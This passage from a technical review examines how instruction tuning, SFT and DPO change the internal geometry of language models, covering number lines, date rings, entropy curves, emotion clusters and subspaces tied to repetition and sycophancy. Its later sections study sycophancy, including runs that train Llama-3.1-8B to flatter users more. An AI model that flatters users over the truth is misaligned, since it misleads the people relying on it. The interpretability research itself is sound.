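The researcher labels each input with its value, averages the activations for each value into a centroid, reduces the centroids to a few dimensions or a table of distances, and tests the result against a hypothesised shape. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, did this for the numbers 4 to 20. Cacioli placed each number in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged over four sentences per number, and computed the distance between every pair of centroids. The next step was to check how well the ranking of these distances matched the ranking that several formulas predict. Two of the formulas were

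$$d_{ij} = |\log x_i - \log x_j| \qquad \text{and} \qquad d_{ij} = |\log x_i - \log x_j| + b_{ij}$$

where $b_{ij}$ is 1 if one number has a single digit and the other has two, and 0 otherwise. The first formula puts the numbers on a smooth line that gets more crowded as they grow. The second adds a jump between 9 and 10.

The formula with the jump fit better in both Llama-3-8B and its instruct version, at all 17 layers in the main analysis. On average, the jump raised the rank correlation by 0.032 in the base model and 0.023 in the instruct model. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.71 times as long as the other steps in the base model and 1.57 times as long in the instruct model.

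When asked which of two numbers was larger, the tuned model was right at least 99.9% of the time, while the base model just favoured one answer position. Tuning made the model able to answer the question but changed little about how it arranged the numbers. The base model may have been able to compare numbers and failed only because of the question format.

Cacioli's test uses distances in the whole activation space, so any other difference between the centroids adds to those distances. The test could therefore miss a shape that occupies only a few dimensions.

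### Supervised multidimensional scaling

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, avoid this problem by first searching for a few directions in which the hypothesised shape appears. Each activation $x_i$ has a label $y_i$. For dates, the label runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. The researcher chooses a distance $d(y_i, y_j)$ that defines the shape, and the method looks for a linear projection $W$ to three dimensions that minimises

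$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\|W(x_i - x_j)\|^2 - d(y_i, y_j)^2\right)^2$$

They tested seven shapes. With $\delta = |y_i - y_j|$, $\delta_{\log} = |\log y_i - \log y_j|$ and $M$ as the largest label, the distances are:

| Shape | Distance |
|---|---|
| Line | $\delta$ |
| Logarithmic line | $\delta_{\log}$ |
| Semicircle | $2\sin(\pi\delta/2)$ |
| Logarithmic semicircle | $2\sin(\pi\delta_{\log}/2)$ |
| Circle | $2\sin(\pi\min(\delta, 1-\delta))$ |
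| Discrete circle | $\min(\delta, M+1-\delta)$ |
| Clusters | 0 if the labels are equal, otherwise 1 |

The distance between the first and last days of the year is 1 on the line, 2 on the semicircle and 0 on the circle. For two dates half a year apart, it is 0.5 on the line, 1.41 on the semicircle and 2 on the circle.

Minimising the objective directly is slow, so Tiblias and colleagues approximate the solution in two steps. The first ignores the activations and works out where each label would sit on the ideal shape. It puts the squared distances $d(y_i, y_j)^2$ in a matrix $D$ and computes

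$$B = -\tfrac{1}{2} H D H$$

where $H$ subtracts the mean from every row and column. The three leading eigenvectors of $B$, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, are the coordinates of the ideal positions $T$. The second step is a regression from the centred activations $X$ to these positions:

$$W = T^\top X\,(X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1}$$

The term $\alpha I$, with $\alpha = 0.1$, makes the projection less sensitive to noise.

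With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, a regression can fit almost any shape to its training data. Tiblias and colleagues therefore score each shape on held-out examples, using a measure called stress:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\|W x_i - W x_j\| - d(y_i, y_j)\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d(y_i, y_j)^2}$$

They report $-\log S$, so a higher score means a better fit, and a stress of 0.1 gives a score of 2.3. When they refit the method with shuffled labels, the circle for dates scored between 0.8 and 1.0 in three tuned models, compared with 1.9 to 2.9 for the true labels. A score near 1 is therefore not evidence of a circle.

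Like CCA, the method is largely unaffected by rotations and stretches, because $W$ can be any linear map. Of the four changes to the weekday ring, only reordering the days would reliably lower the score. A similar score in two models therefore doesn't mean the shape has the same proportions or directions in both. To compare directions, a researcher could measure the overlap between the subspaces the two projections pick out.

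### Dates, durations and historical events

Tiblias and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt describes three people and ends with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". The eight tasks cover dates, durations, frequencies, times of day and historical events, with some variants that ask about the season or part of the day. The researchers read the activation at the last token.

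For most tasks, the shape that fit the tuned model best was among the base model's top three. This is a low bar with seven candidates, since a shape picked at random would pass three times in seven. The researchers name durations, frequencies and historical events as exceptions, but their detailed scores show a logarithmic line fitting durations and frequencies best in all three families, both before and after tuning. These are the scores for the main shape in each task, base model first:

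| Concept and shape | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, circle | 1.86 → 2.27 | 2.52 → 2.86 | 2.81 → 2.61 |
| Durations, logarithmic line | 2.72 → 2.94 | 2.82 → 2.72 | 2.62 → 3.27 |
| Frequencies, logarithmic line | 3.43 → 3.57 | 3.20 → 3.58 | 3.46 → 3.66 |
| Historical events, semicircle | 0.67 → 1.99 | 1.59 → 1.89 | 0.83 → 1.87 |
| Times of day, circle | 1.19 → 1.21 | 1.22 → 1.13 | 1.40 → 1.18 |

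Tiblias and colleagues describe the date rings as tighter in the tuned models. The scores support this for Llama and Qwen, but Gemma's ring fits slightly worse after tuning. The method fits individual activations instead of centroids, so a lower score could mean that the ring is distorted or just that the activations scatter more widely around it.

Scores changed most for historical events. These prompts date a birth by an event, such as the day Pius X became Pope, so the model has to recall when the event happened. Base Llama's score of 0.67 is about what the tuned model gets with shuffled labels (0.72), so the base model shows no sign of a semicircle at the last token. Perhaps only the tuned models had worked out the dates by that token, in which case tuning changed when the model retrieves a date, not how it represents one. The prompts may also differ between the base and tuned models,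 because the researchers keep only examples that the model answered correctly.

### Curves for entropy and surprise

*From Simulation to Enaction* compares directions as well as shapes, using the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers wanted to know whether a tuned model treats text that it wrote itself differently from other text. They studied features based on entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token:

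$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of 0 nats, and one evenly split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Surprise is $-\log p$ for the token that appears. The eight features include the entropy of the current prediction and of the next one, the entropy and surprise associated with the token just read, the surprise of the token before it, and running averages over earlier or later tokens.

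For each feature, the researchers sorted the activations at layer 21 (of 80) by feature value, divided them into bins holding equal numbers of activations, and averaged each bin to get a centroid. The centroids formed ordered curves in both models. To compare the models, the researchers centred the centroids and took the cosine between those from bins with matching feature values. They also compared the shapes of the curves using CKA.

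When both models read the same kind of web text, which neither had written, the curves kept roughly the same directions. The cosine was between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight features. For the eighth, the entropy of the prediction for the token just read, the cosine was 0.07 and the CKA was 0.19.

When the tuned model read its own chat answers and the base model still read web text, every cosine was negative, from −0.06 to −0.38. CKA was at least 0.79 for six features, so the researchers conclude that the curves mostly kept their shape but rotated. The exceptions were again the entropy for the token just read (0.16), along with the surprise of the previous token (0.23).

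The evidence that the shape survived is weaker than it looks, because any two nearly straight curves with their bins in the same order would probably have a high CKA. For two straight lines, CKA is the squared correlation between the positions of the matched points, so a correlation of 0.9 gives a CKA of 0.81. The paper's main text also gives a CKA of only 0.2 to 0.5 for this comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for layer 21.

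The negative cosines may not indicate a rotation either, because centring each set of centroids on its own average can also produce them. The tuned model's median entropy is 1.74 nats on web text but 0.02 on its own answers. Suppose both models represent entropy along the same line, but the centroids average 1.7 nats in one set and 0.1 in the other. After centring, the centroid for 0.5 nats is at −1.2 in the first set and +0.4 in the second, so the cosine between them is −1 although the line hasn't moved. The paper describes the centroids only as "centered", so it is unclear whether this affected the results. A rotation into unrelated directions would give cosines close to zero, which the main text describes across all the layers.

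The researcher could avoid the problem by subtracting the centroid for 0.2 nats from the centroid for 0.8 nats in each condition, then taking the cosine between the two differences. In the example above, the cosine would be 1.

Even a real rotation might not affect the model's behaviour. Steering the tuned model along its own entropy curve barely changed its output entropy, but steering along the surprise curve changed it.

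### Separating tuning from the text

Comparing the base model on web text with the tuned model on its own answers changes the model, the chat format and the source of the text at once. To isolate the source, the researchers kept the tuned model and the chat format fixed and replaced its answers with ones written by Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The centroids for the two sets of answers occupied nearly orthogonal subspaces, almost as different as in the original comparison. The researchers infer that the difference depends mainly on whether the model wrote the text itself. If this control used the same centred cosines, it could have the same problem with averages, because the tuned model also has higher entropy on other models' answers.

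Besides authorship, the control probably also changes the quality and style of the answers, because Qwen's model has 3 billion parameters and Llama's has 70 billion. Answers from another large model, or paraphrases of Llama's own, would help separate the effect of authorship from the effects of quality and style.

The researchers built centroids for four combinations of model and text:

| Model | Web text | Qwen's chat answers | Tuned Llama's chat answers |
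|---|---|---|---|
| Base Llama | Yes | No | No |
| Tuned Llama | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most important untested combination is the base model reading the tuned model's answers. If its curves also turned, the text would explain the change, and tuning would have contributed little beyond producing that text. If they stayed where they were on web text, tuning would have taught the model to respond differently to its own writing. A separate test of output entropy gives some indirect evidence for the second possibility. The base model's entropy was similar on the tuned model's answers and on those of other models, while the tuned model had noticeably lower entropy on its own answers.

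To attribute a difference between the two models to tuning, a researcher has to run both on the same text, preferably including text that each of them wrote. If each model instead read its usual kind of text, the researcher would conclude that tuning turned these curves, even though the curves of the same two models stay almost in place when both read only web text.

The prompt can also change a manifold's shape within a single model. Tiblias and colleagues gave a tuned Llama similar statements about dates, followed by different questions. At the last token, the dates formed a ring when the question was who did something first, and clusters when it was who did it in a particular season. David and Fomin (2026) found in *Context Is King* that the same tokens could form either a cycle or a branching tree, depending on a rule in the prompt. In larger models, the shape set by the prompt usually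 prevailed over the one learned in pretraining. If a tuned model follows such rules more closely than its base model, the same prompt could produce different shapes in the two models even if they stored identical knowledge of weekdays.

### Emotions in Llama and Gemma

Emotions don't have a single order, but researchers can still label texts by emotion and test whether texts with the same label group together. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) did this for base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It used 80 texts that name emotions explicitly and 96 vignettes that convey them only through the situation, such as a table set for two beside an urn. Both sets cover the same eight emotions.

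Keeman measured grouping with the silhouette score. For each text, let $a$ be its average distance to texts with the same emotion and $b$ its average distance to texts with the nearest other emotion. The silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

It is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The same texts can also be grouped by set, which shows whether the model separates texts with emotion words from those without. The average scores were:

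| Model | By emotion, base → tuned | By set, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.042 → 0.040 | 0.108 → 0.129 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.044 → 0.091 | 0.117 → 0.066 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.089 → 0.038 | 0.072 → 0.133 |

Tuning sharpened the grouping by emotion in Llama-3-8B and weakened it in Gemma-2-9B. Even the highest score, 0.09, is low. It means roughly that a text is only 10% farther from the nearest other emotion than from its own. A classifier trained to recognise the eight emotions in the vignettes worked about equally well on both versions of Llama-3-8B, so the information was present before tuning even if its arrangement changed.

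The choice of layer might explain the opposite results. Keeman measured the geometry at each model's peak layer, where a classifier best distinguished the emotions. For the texts with emotion words, the peak moved from layer 18 in base Llama-3-8B to layer 32 in the tuned version, but from layer 33 in base Gemma to layer 22 in the tuned version. If the silhouette scores come from these layers, the version measured at the later layer had the sharper grouping in both families. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two peaks were only one layer apart and the score hardly changed. Measuring both versions at every layer would show whether the choice of layer explains the results.

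Keeman calls the geometric results exploratory. Another 48 tests checked whether texts about the same emotion were more alike than texts about different emotions when their topics varied. None was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the tests had little statistical power because there were only 12 vignettes per emotion.

Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, compared base and tuned Gemma 2 in a much larger study covering three model sizes, including the 9B pair that Keeman used. Hollowell followed a method that Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) developed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Claude generated 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, and Hollowell ran all of them through every model. Hollowell then averaged the activations for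 each emotion at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, subtracted the average over all stories, and removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues.

Before collecting the data, Hollowell set the smallest change that would count as meaningful for most measures. At the chosen layer, no change from tuning reached its minimum. The first principal component tracks how pleasant an emotion is, and its correlation with human ratings rose by an average of 0.056, below the minimum of 0.15. The cosines between pairs of emotions hardly changed, and the base and tuned tables agreed at above 0.99 for every model size. Resampling the stories within one model usually gave an agreement of at least 0.9976, so tuning had a real but very small effect. In the 9B pair, the share of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours from the same family rose from 0.748 to 0.758. Keeman measured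 a different quantity, but this one shows no sign of a large reorganisation in Gemma.

Part of the agreement may come from the stories' vocabulary. Hollowell also built emotion vectors from the models' token embeddings alone, before any layer had processed the text. These correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at about 0.5, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 at the chosen layer. Claude wrote all the stories, so the comparison can't show what happens when a tuned Gemma processes text it wrote itself.

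Small average changes can still be concentrated in a few concepts. Hollowell aligned the two main axes of each pair of base and tuned models and ranked the emotions by how far they had moved. "Regretful" was among the top five of 171 at every model size, "guilty" among the top six and "remorseful" among the top thirteen. The rankings for the smallest and largest models correlated at 0.81. A test of whether tuning particularly affects moral emotions about oneself found no detectable effect, but it included only seven such emotions. Hollowell did not register this analysis in advance, so its findings are best treated as tentative.

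### Choosing the concept first

On text that neither model wrote, the representations of numbers, dates and emotions in these studies mostly kept their arrangement after tuning, and most of the entropy and surprise curves kept their directions. This makes sense if pretraining teaches the model how such concepts relate and tuning mainly changes how it uses them. It may also reflect what researchers chose to measure, since calendars and number lines are easy to label and developers have little reason to change them during instruction tuning.

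For each method, someone must name a concept and assign its values before the comparison starts. Supervised multidimensional scaling also needs a list of possible shapes, and it can rank only those shapes. If a model represents years as a twisting curve but the list contains only lines and circles, one of those will still rank first. The labels can also contain assumptions. For example, Tiblias and colleagues treat December as cold, which is wrong for much of the southern hemisphere.

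Entropy and surprise require less of this work because they are computed from the model's own predictions. But tuning changes those predictions, so the same token can have an entropy of 2 nats in the base model and 0.5 in the tuned one. The token then falls into different bins, and bins with the same value in the two models may contain quite different text.

A long list of concepts helps. Hollowell could see the guilt-related emotions move because the list included 171 emotions. But someone checking a new model for unexpected changes may not know which concepts to list. The unsupervised grouping of SAE latents could suggest candidates, which a researcher could then label and compare. Behaviours such as sycophancy have no natural order, so they need a different method.

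## Behaviour subspaces under supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

Wang and colleagues study behaviours such as sycophancy by fitting a chart, or flat subspace, to a model's internal states as it processes responses with and without the behaviour. They then track the chart through training. They conclude that SFT rewrites the geometry behind a behaviour, while reward optimisation mostly reweights geometry the model already had. Their charts moved further under SFT, but SFT also changed the behaviour far more, so the difference may reflect how much each model learned more than the training objective.

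### From labelled responses to a chart

Wang and colleagues chose two very different behaviours: sycophancy and repetition (generating the same words in a loop). They used 1,368 repetitive responses and 1,368 ordinary ones, plus 3,480 pairs of sycophantic and truthful answers to the same prompts. In these pairs, a larger model marked the words that state each answer's position on the user's claim, succeeding for 6,678 of the 6,960 answers.

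They build and compare charts in four steps:

1. Run the model on the responses and record its MLP units. Each layer's MLP computes a long list of unit activations, and a matrix called the down-projection converts the list into the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 units in each of 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. Average each unit over the marked words, or over the repeated passage.
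2. Train a classifier to recognise the behaviour from these averages, with an L1 penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. Keep the units with positive weights. In Llama-3.1-8B this leaves 26 units for repetition and 92 for sycophancy.
3. Run principal component analysis on the selected units and keep enough components to explain 90% of their variance. These components span the chart.
4. Repeat the process at later checkpoints, and compute the projector overlap and principal angles between each new chart and the base model's.

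The selection method comes from *H-Neurons* (2025), a study of hallucination. The classifier has to distinguish the marked words of a sycophantic answer from the marked words of a truthful answer and from the unmarked text in both answers. The comparisons with unmarked text should exclude units that respond to any statement of opinion or to the topic of the conversation.

The third step ignores the labels, so the chart can include a lot of variation unrelated to the behaviour. For sycophancy charts built from activations, Wang and colleagues report that the cosine between the first component and the classifier's direction averaged 0.06 over 23 models and was 0.003 in Llama-3.1-8B, which is no better than a random direction would do. The main axis of these charts therefore mostly reflects something about the text other than sycophancy.

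The models also read the responses instead of writing them, so every checkpoint gets the same input. This avoids mixing the effects of the model with those of the text, a problem that complicated the entropy curves. However, the chart shows how a model processes sycophantic text, which may differ from its state when it is about to flatter someone.

### Activation and contribution

A unit can be very active and still have little effect on the layer's output. Wang and colleagues therefore build each chart in two feature spaces. Activation space (ACT) contains the averages described above. The second space, normalised output contribution (NOC), is meant to measure how much each unit contributes to what the MLP writes. If unit $j$ has activation $a_j$ and the down-projection multiplies it by the vector $w_j$, the MLP's output is $m = \sum_j a_j w_j$, and the unit's contribution is

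$$\nu_j = \frac{\langle a_j w_j,\, m\rangle}{\|m\|^2}$$

The contributions of all the units in a layer add up to 1. Suppose $m$ has length 2 and one unit adds a vector of length 1. The unit's contribution is 0.5 if that vector points the same way as $m$, −0.5 if it points the opposite way and 0 if it is perpendicular.

The experiments used a simpler quantity, $|a_j|\,\|w_j\| / \|m\|$, which equals 0.5 in all three cases. The reported NOC charts therefore show the size of each unit's contribution but not whether it supports or opposes the layer's output.

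### Three ways a behaviour can change

Let $h$ be the vector of selected features and let the columns of $U$ span the chart. Wang and colleagues approximate the log-odds of the behaviour, near the observed data, as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx \beta^\top z + \tau, \qquad z = U^\top h$$

where $z$ is the state's position in the chart. Training can move the chart itself, $U$, which they call rewriting. It can also change where states fall in the chart, $z$, which they call occupancy, or change the readout, which consists of the gain $\beta$ and the threshold $\tau$. They group changes in occupancy and readout together as reweighting.

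These changes can have the same effect on the model's behaviour. In a one-dimensional chart with $\beta = 2$ and $\tau = -1$, a state at $z = 1$ has log-odds of 1, so the behaviour has a probability of 0.73. The probability falls to 0.27 if training moves the state to $z = 0$, reduces $\beta$ to 0, or lowers $\tau$ to −3.

They estimate occupancy as the average of $\|z\|^2$ over responses with the behaviour minus the average over responses without it. Because the position is squared, a move from $z = 1$ to $z = -1$ doesn't change the estimate. To estimate gain, they push the model's activations along the chart and measure how quickly the log-odds change.

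They also test whether the old chart still works after training. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the average positions of the two classes, and $\Sigma$ the average covariance within a class. The separation is $G = \Delta\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu$, a squared distance measured relative to the spread. Anchored retention is

$$R = \frac{G \text{ of the new model's states in the base chart}}{G \text{ of the new model's states in its own chart}}$$

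A retention near 1 means the base chart separates the classes about as well as the new one. Retention can exceed 1 because the components that explain the most variance are not always the ones that separate the classes best.

### Charts in 23 models

Wang and colleagues fitted charts to 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. The classifier kept 20 to 61 units for repetition and 42 to 101 for sycophancy. In ACT, the charts averaged 17 dimensions for repetition and 9 for sycophancy. In NOC, the sycophancy charts had about 25 dimensions, so the sycophancy units respond in a few shared patterns but contribute in more varied ones.

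Units in different architectures don't correspond, so the researchers compared the sycophancy charts by CCA, using the positions that the same responses occupy in each model's chart. As a control, they repeated the analysis with equally many randomly chosen units. These are the averages over pairs of models:

| Measure | ACT, selected | ACT, random | NOC, selected | NOC, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
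| First canonical correlation | 0.938 | 0.667 | 0.974 | 0.817 |
| Average canonical correlation | 0.515 | 0.222 | 0.648 | 0.233 |
| Best match among the top two components | 0.784 | 0.266 | 0.958 | 0.495 |
| Linear prediction of the whole chart | 0.473 | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.234 |

The high first correlation means little on its own, because random units come close to it. The random units must share real information about the text, perhaps its length or topic. With 6,678 responses and about 66 units per model, overfitting to unrelated noise would give a first correlation of roughly 0.2 at most.

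The average correlation is more informative, since the selected units score more than twice as high as random ones. But in every model, the classifier selected units that predict the same labels on the same responses, so their activity should correlate across models even if the models produce sycophancy in different ways. Units selected to predict an unrelated property of the responses would be a fairer control. Wang and colleagues describe a control with shuffled labels but give no results for it.

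Ten of the pairs consist of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Their average canonical correlation was 0.754 in ACT, compared with 0.627 for all pairs within a family and 0.480 for pairs from different families. Instruction tuning therefore seems to change the chart less than changing the model's size or architecture does. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap from 1 comes from tuning, because no two charts fitted to different responses in the same model were compared.

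In the same ten pairs, the separation between repetitive and ordinary text rose after tuning in about half and fell in the rest. Gain rose in seven of the ten in each feature space. Tuning made Llama-3.1-8B repeat itself less but made steering affect it more, with the repetition score falling from 0.908 to 0.760 and the gain in ACT rising from 0.09 to 0.18. Public models differ in data and training recipe, so these pairs can't show which stage of tuning caused the changes.

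### Steering along the chart

A chart that separates two kinds of text might play no part in producing either. To test this for repetition, Wang and colleagues changed the selected units' activations $x$ as the model generated text:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, U U^\top (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation. The part of $x - \mu$ inside the chart triples at $\alpha = 2$, disappears at $\alpha = -1$ and reverses at $\alpha = -2$. A second test scaled the selected units directly.

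Raising $\alpha$ from $-2$ to $2$ increased repetition in all 23 models. The average rise was 0.119 for the chart and 0.029 for scaling the units. The largest rise was in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, from 0.322 to 0.840. The text stayed about as fluent. Its perplexity, which measures how improbable each token is under the unmodified model, typically changed by about 0.2. In 15 of the models, repetition never fell as $\alpha$ increased, and in the others it mostly levelled off or dipped at the highest setting.

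A consistent direction across 23 models is good evidence that the selected units affect repetition, but weaker evidence for the chart in particular, because there are no results for random subspaces of the same units. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model used for all the training runs, the chart changed repetition by only 0.033. The model already scored about 0.9, which left little room for an increase, but reversing the chart component didn't reduce repetition much either. For sycophancy, the paper reports gains without full steering curves. In NOC, the gains averaged 0.06 and were slightly negative in two models.

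### The controlled training runs

To compare training methods directly, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more of each behaviour ("up") or less of it ("down"). For each behaviour and direction, they ran SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. SFT trains the model to imitate the bad responses (up) or the good ones (down), while DPO trains it to prefer one kind to the other.

For repetition, a larger model produced the good responses by taking each repetitive response up to the end of the first cycle of its loop and writing a new continuation. This gave about 756,000 pairs, but each run used only a fraction of them. The sycophancy runs used the 3,480 pairs described above.

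The table gives two measures of behaviour. The first is the probability the model assigns to responses showing the behaviour. For repetition, the second is the rate at which three-character sequences repeat, and for sycophancy, it is a preference score.

| Run | Overlap with base | Mean angle | Retention | Probability | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | | | | | |
| SFT up | 0.693 | 27.8° | 0.94 | 0.968 | 0.723 |
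| SFT down | 0.711 | 25.8° | 0.94 | 0.920 | 0.372 |
| DPO up | 0.960 | 3.6° | 1.10 | 0.918 | 0.403 |
| DPO down | 0.920 | 7.2° | 1.05 | 0.885 | 0.434 |
| SFT, then DPO up | 0.598 | 36.1° | 0.90 | 0.967 | 0.942 |
| SFT, then DPO down | 0.604 | 35.2° | 0.70 | 0.596 | 0.565 |
| **Sycophancy** | | | | | |
| SFT up | 0.773 | 24.7° | 0.97 | 0.886 | 0.646 |
| SFT down | 0.804 | 22.0° | 0.81 | 0.442 | 0.330 |
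| DPO up | 0.938 | 10.1° | 1.00 | 0.370 | 0.474 |
| DPO down | 0.939 | 9.7° | 0.99 | 0.342 | 0.436 |
| SFT, then DPO up | 0.721 | 29.0° | 0.88 | 0.851 | 0.666 |
| SFT, then DPO down | 0.695 | 30.9° | 0.82 | 0.389 | 0.297 |

The average overlap with the base chart was 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO alone. The average angles were 25.1 and 7.6 degrees, respectively. The gap between SFT and DPO appeared early in training and persisted, so the chart stayed close to the base chart throughout DPO.

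DPO after SFT moved all four charts even farther from the base chart, and their average overlap with it fell to 0.654. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe this second stage as working within the geometry that SFT had established. Overlaps between the final charts and the SFT charts would show how far DPO moved the charts from where SFT had left them.

### Behaviour changed much less under DPO

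DPO models trained in opposite directions ended up behaving similarly. For sycophancy, the probability of the behaviour differed by 0.444 between SFT-up and SFT-down but by only 0.029 between DPO-up and DPO-down. The corresponding differences in preference score were 0.316 and 0.038. For repetition, the model trained with DPO to repeat itself had a slightly lower repetition rate (0.403) than the one trained not to (0.434).

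Comparison with the base model supports the same conclusion. The base model's repetition score in the 23-model study was 0.908. If that score uses the same measure, DPO raised or lowered it by at most 0.023, and SFT-down didn't lower it (its score was 0.920), although SFT-down's text had the lowest repetition rate of the six models.

The training settings probably explain much of this. SFT used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for 100 to 600 steps, and DPO used $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for 60 steps. With the optimiser in these runs, the learning rate largely determines the size of each step, and the learning rate summed over all steps was 33 to 200 times larger for SFT. DPO may therefore have preserved the chart partly because the model learned very little.

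The sycophancy checkpoints suggest that DPO moved the chart very little. After only six steps, while the learning rate was still warming up, both DPO runs had an overlap of 0.9498, an angle of 9.06 degrees and a sycophancy probability of 0.3550. The two runs had opposite goals and would be unlikely to agree this closely if training had caused the movement, so an overlap of about 0.95 is probably what the method gives for a model that has hardly changed. By the end of training, DPO had lowered the overlap by another 0.011.

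If 9.06 degrees is the measurement floor, SFT turned the sycophancy chart by an average of 14.3 degrees beyond it, and DPO by 0.8. Dividing these angles by the difference in probability between the up and down runs gives 32 degrees per unit of behaviour for SFT and 29 for DPO. These rough figures are weak evidence, because angles don't subtract exactly and the DPO changes are tiny, but they don't suggest that DPO moves the chart less than SFT for the same change in behaviour.

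The evidence for reweighting is even weaker. If DPO changed behaviour by reweighting, occupancy or gain should have shifted. Wang and colleagues find that DPO alone usually changed both modestly, and that the results depended on the behaviour, the feature space and the steering method. They suggest that changes in the threshold, or in something their occupancy measure misses, could explain the remaining change in behaviour.

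One run does fit their account better. When DPO-up followed SFT-up on sycophancy, the perplexity of truthful answers rose from 11.7 to 1,485, which means their average log-probability per token fell by almost five nats. But the overlap with the base chart fell by only 0.05. The probability of sycophantic answers also fell slightly, though, so the run mostly suppressed the truthful answers.

### What the overlaps count

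The number of dimensions $k$ in each comparison can be calculated from the published projection distance $d$, since $S = 1 - d^2/k$. For sycophancy, $k$ was 28 or 29, which matches the base model's 29-dimensional chart in NOC and not its eight-dimensional chart in ACT. Wang and colleagues report selecting 92 units in total across all the checkpoints. Two random 29-dimensional subspaces of a 92-dimensional space would have an expected overlap of $29/92 \approx 0.32$. When overlap is rescaled so that chance is 0 and identical charts score 1, SFT averages 0.69 and DPO 0.91. Both methods left the chart much closer to the original than a random subspace would be, but SFT moved it more than DPO did.

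The repetition figures are harder to interpret. Here $k$ was between 22 and 25, and the stated total is 26 units. Two 24-dimensional subspaces of a 26-dimensional space must share at least 22 dimensions, so their overlap can't be lower than 0.917. But SFT-up used 24 dimensions and scored 0.693, so the real space must have had more than 26 dimensions. We can't calculate the chance level without knowing how many.

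DPO's repetition scores are also suspiciously exact. The overlap of 0.960 is 24/25 and the mean angle of 3.6 degrees is 90/25, so one direction out of 25 must have turned by 90 degrees while the other 24 stayed in place. In the other run, the scores are 23/25 and $2 \times 90/25$, so two directions turned by 90 degrees. A gradual change in the representation would tilt many directions slightly. The pattern makes more sense if the classifier at the later checkpoint selected one or two different units. The chart has nearly as many dimensions as there are selected units, so it spans almost their whole space, and the overlap mostly measures how many selected units the two checkpoints share.

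The low overlaps after SFT may partly reflect an unstable choice of units. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested the same selection method on hallucination. The chosen units predicted hallucinations well, but they came from larger groups of correlated units that carried the same information. A small change in the activations could make the classifier choose a different unit from the same group, which would turn one axis of the chart by 90 degrees even though the model represents the behaviour as before. The L1 penalty also favours units with large activations, and Wang and colleagues did not standardise the activations before training the classifier. Fine-tuning that rescales some units could therefore change the selection.

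A simple way to estimate the noise would be to fit the classifier separately to two halves of the responses in the base model and compute the overlap between the two charts. If they overlapped by only 0.75, the result for SFT would be within the noise. Using the base model's units for every checkpoint would separate the movement of the chart from the choice of units.

The researchers also appear to have fitted the sycophancy charts to the same 3,480 pairs that they used for training. SFT-down went through the truthful answers about 13 times and reached a perplexity of 1.28 on them, so it typically gave each correct token a probability of about 0.78. The model had largely memorised the text, and that alone could change its internal states. Testing on new prompts would show whether the chart for sycophancy moved or only the chart for these particular answers. The repetition runs avoid this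 problem because their training data came from a separate, much larger collection.

### The old chart still works after SFT

Anchored retention evaluates the new model's states in the base model's chart, so it depends less on which units the new classifier picks. Wang and colleagues take retention far below 1 to mean that a behaviour has moved into a new chart. After SFT alone, retention was between 0.81 and 0.97.

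The lowest of these scores was for SFT-down on sycophancy, where the separation $G$ was 17.7 in the new model's own chart and therefore about 14.4 in the base chart. If the two classes were normally distributed with equal spread, a classifier would mislabel about 1.8% of responses using the new chart and 2.9% using the base chart. By this measure, SFT left most of the original geometry usable even in this case. Only the repetition model trained with SFT-down and then DPO-down scored much lower, at 0.70.

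High retention doesn't prove that the model still uses the old chart to produce the behaviour. Sycophantic and truthful answers contain different words, so the base model's units might separate the two kinds of answer in almost any model fine-tuned from it.

Wang and colleagues also plotted how four pairs of answers move through the base chart, token by token. After DPO-up, the paths mostly stayed in the region that the base model's states occupy. After SFT-up, the paths for truthful and sycophantic answers both shifted to the same side, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the base chart no longer fits. But the charts are centred, so a shift that affects both answers equally would not lower the overlap. By their definition, it would be a change in occupancy, so SFT may change occupancy as well as the chart itself.

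### Objective or size of update

There is a theoretical reason to expect preference training to leave a chart in place. For two candidate tokens, the difference between their log-probabilities is $\langle h, v\rangle$, where $h$ is the model's final hidden state and $v$ is the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. The most direct way to increase this difference is to shift $h$ along $v$. *MetaSteer* (2026) extends this to an approximation of DPO as a whole:

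$$h_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha d$$

If every state moved by the same vector, the overlap would stay at exactly 1. But the approximation concerns the final hidden state, whereas the charts cover MLP units throughout the network. The approximation is also local, so longer training could take the model outside the range where it holds.

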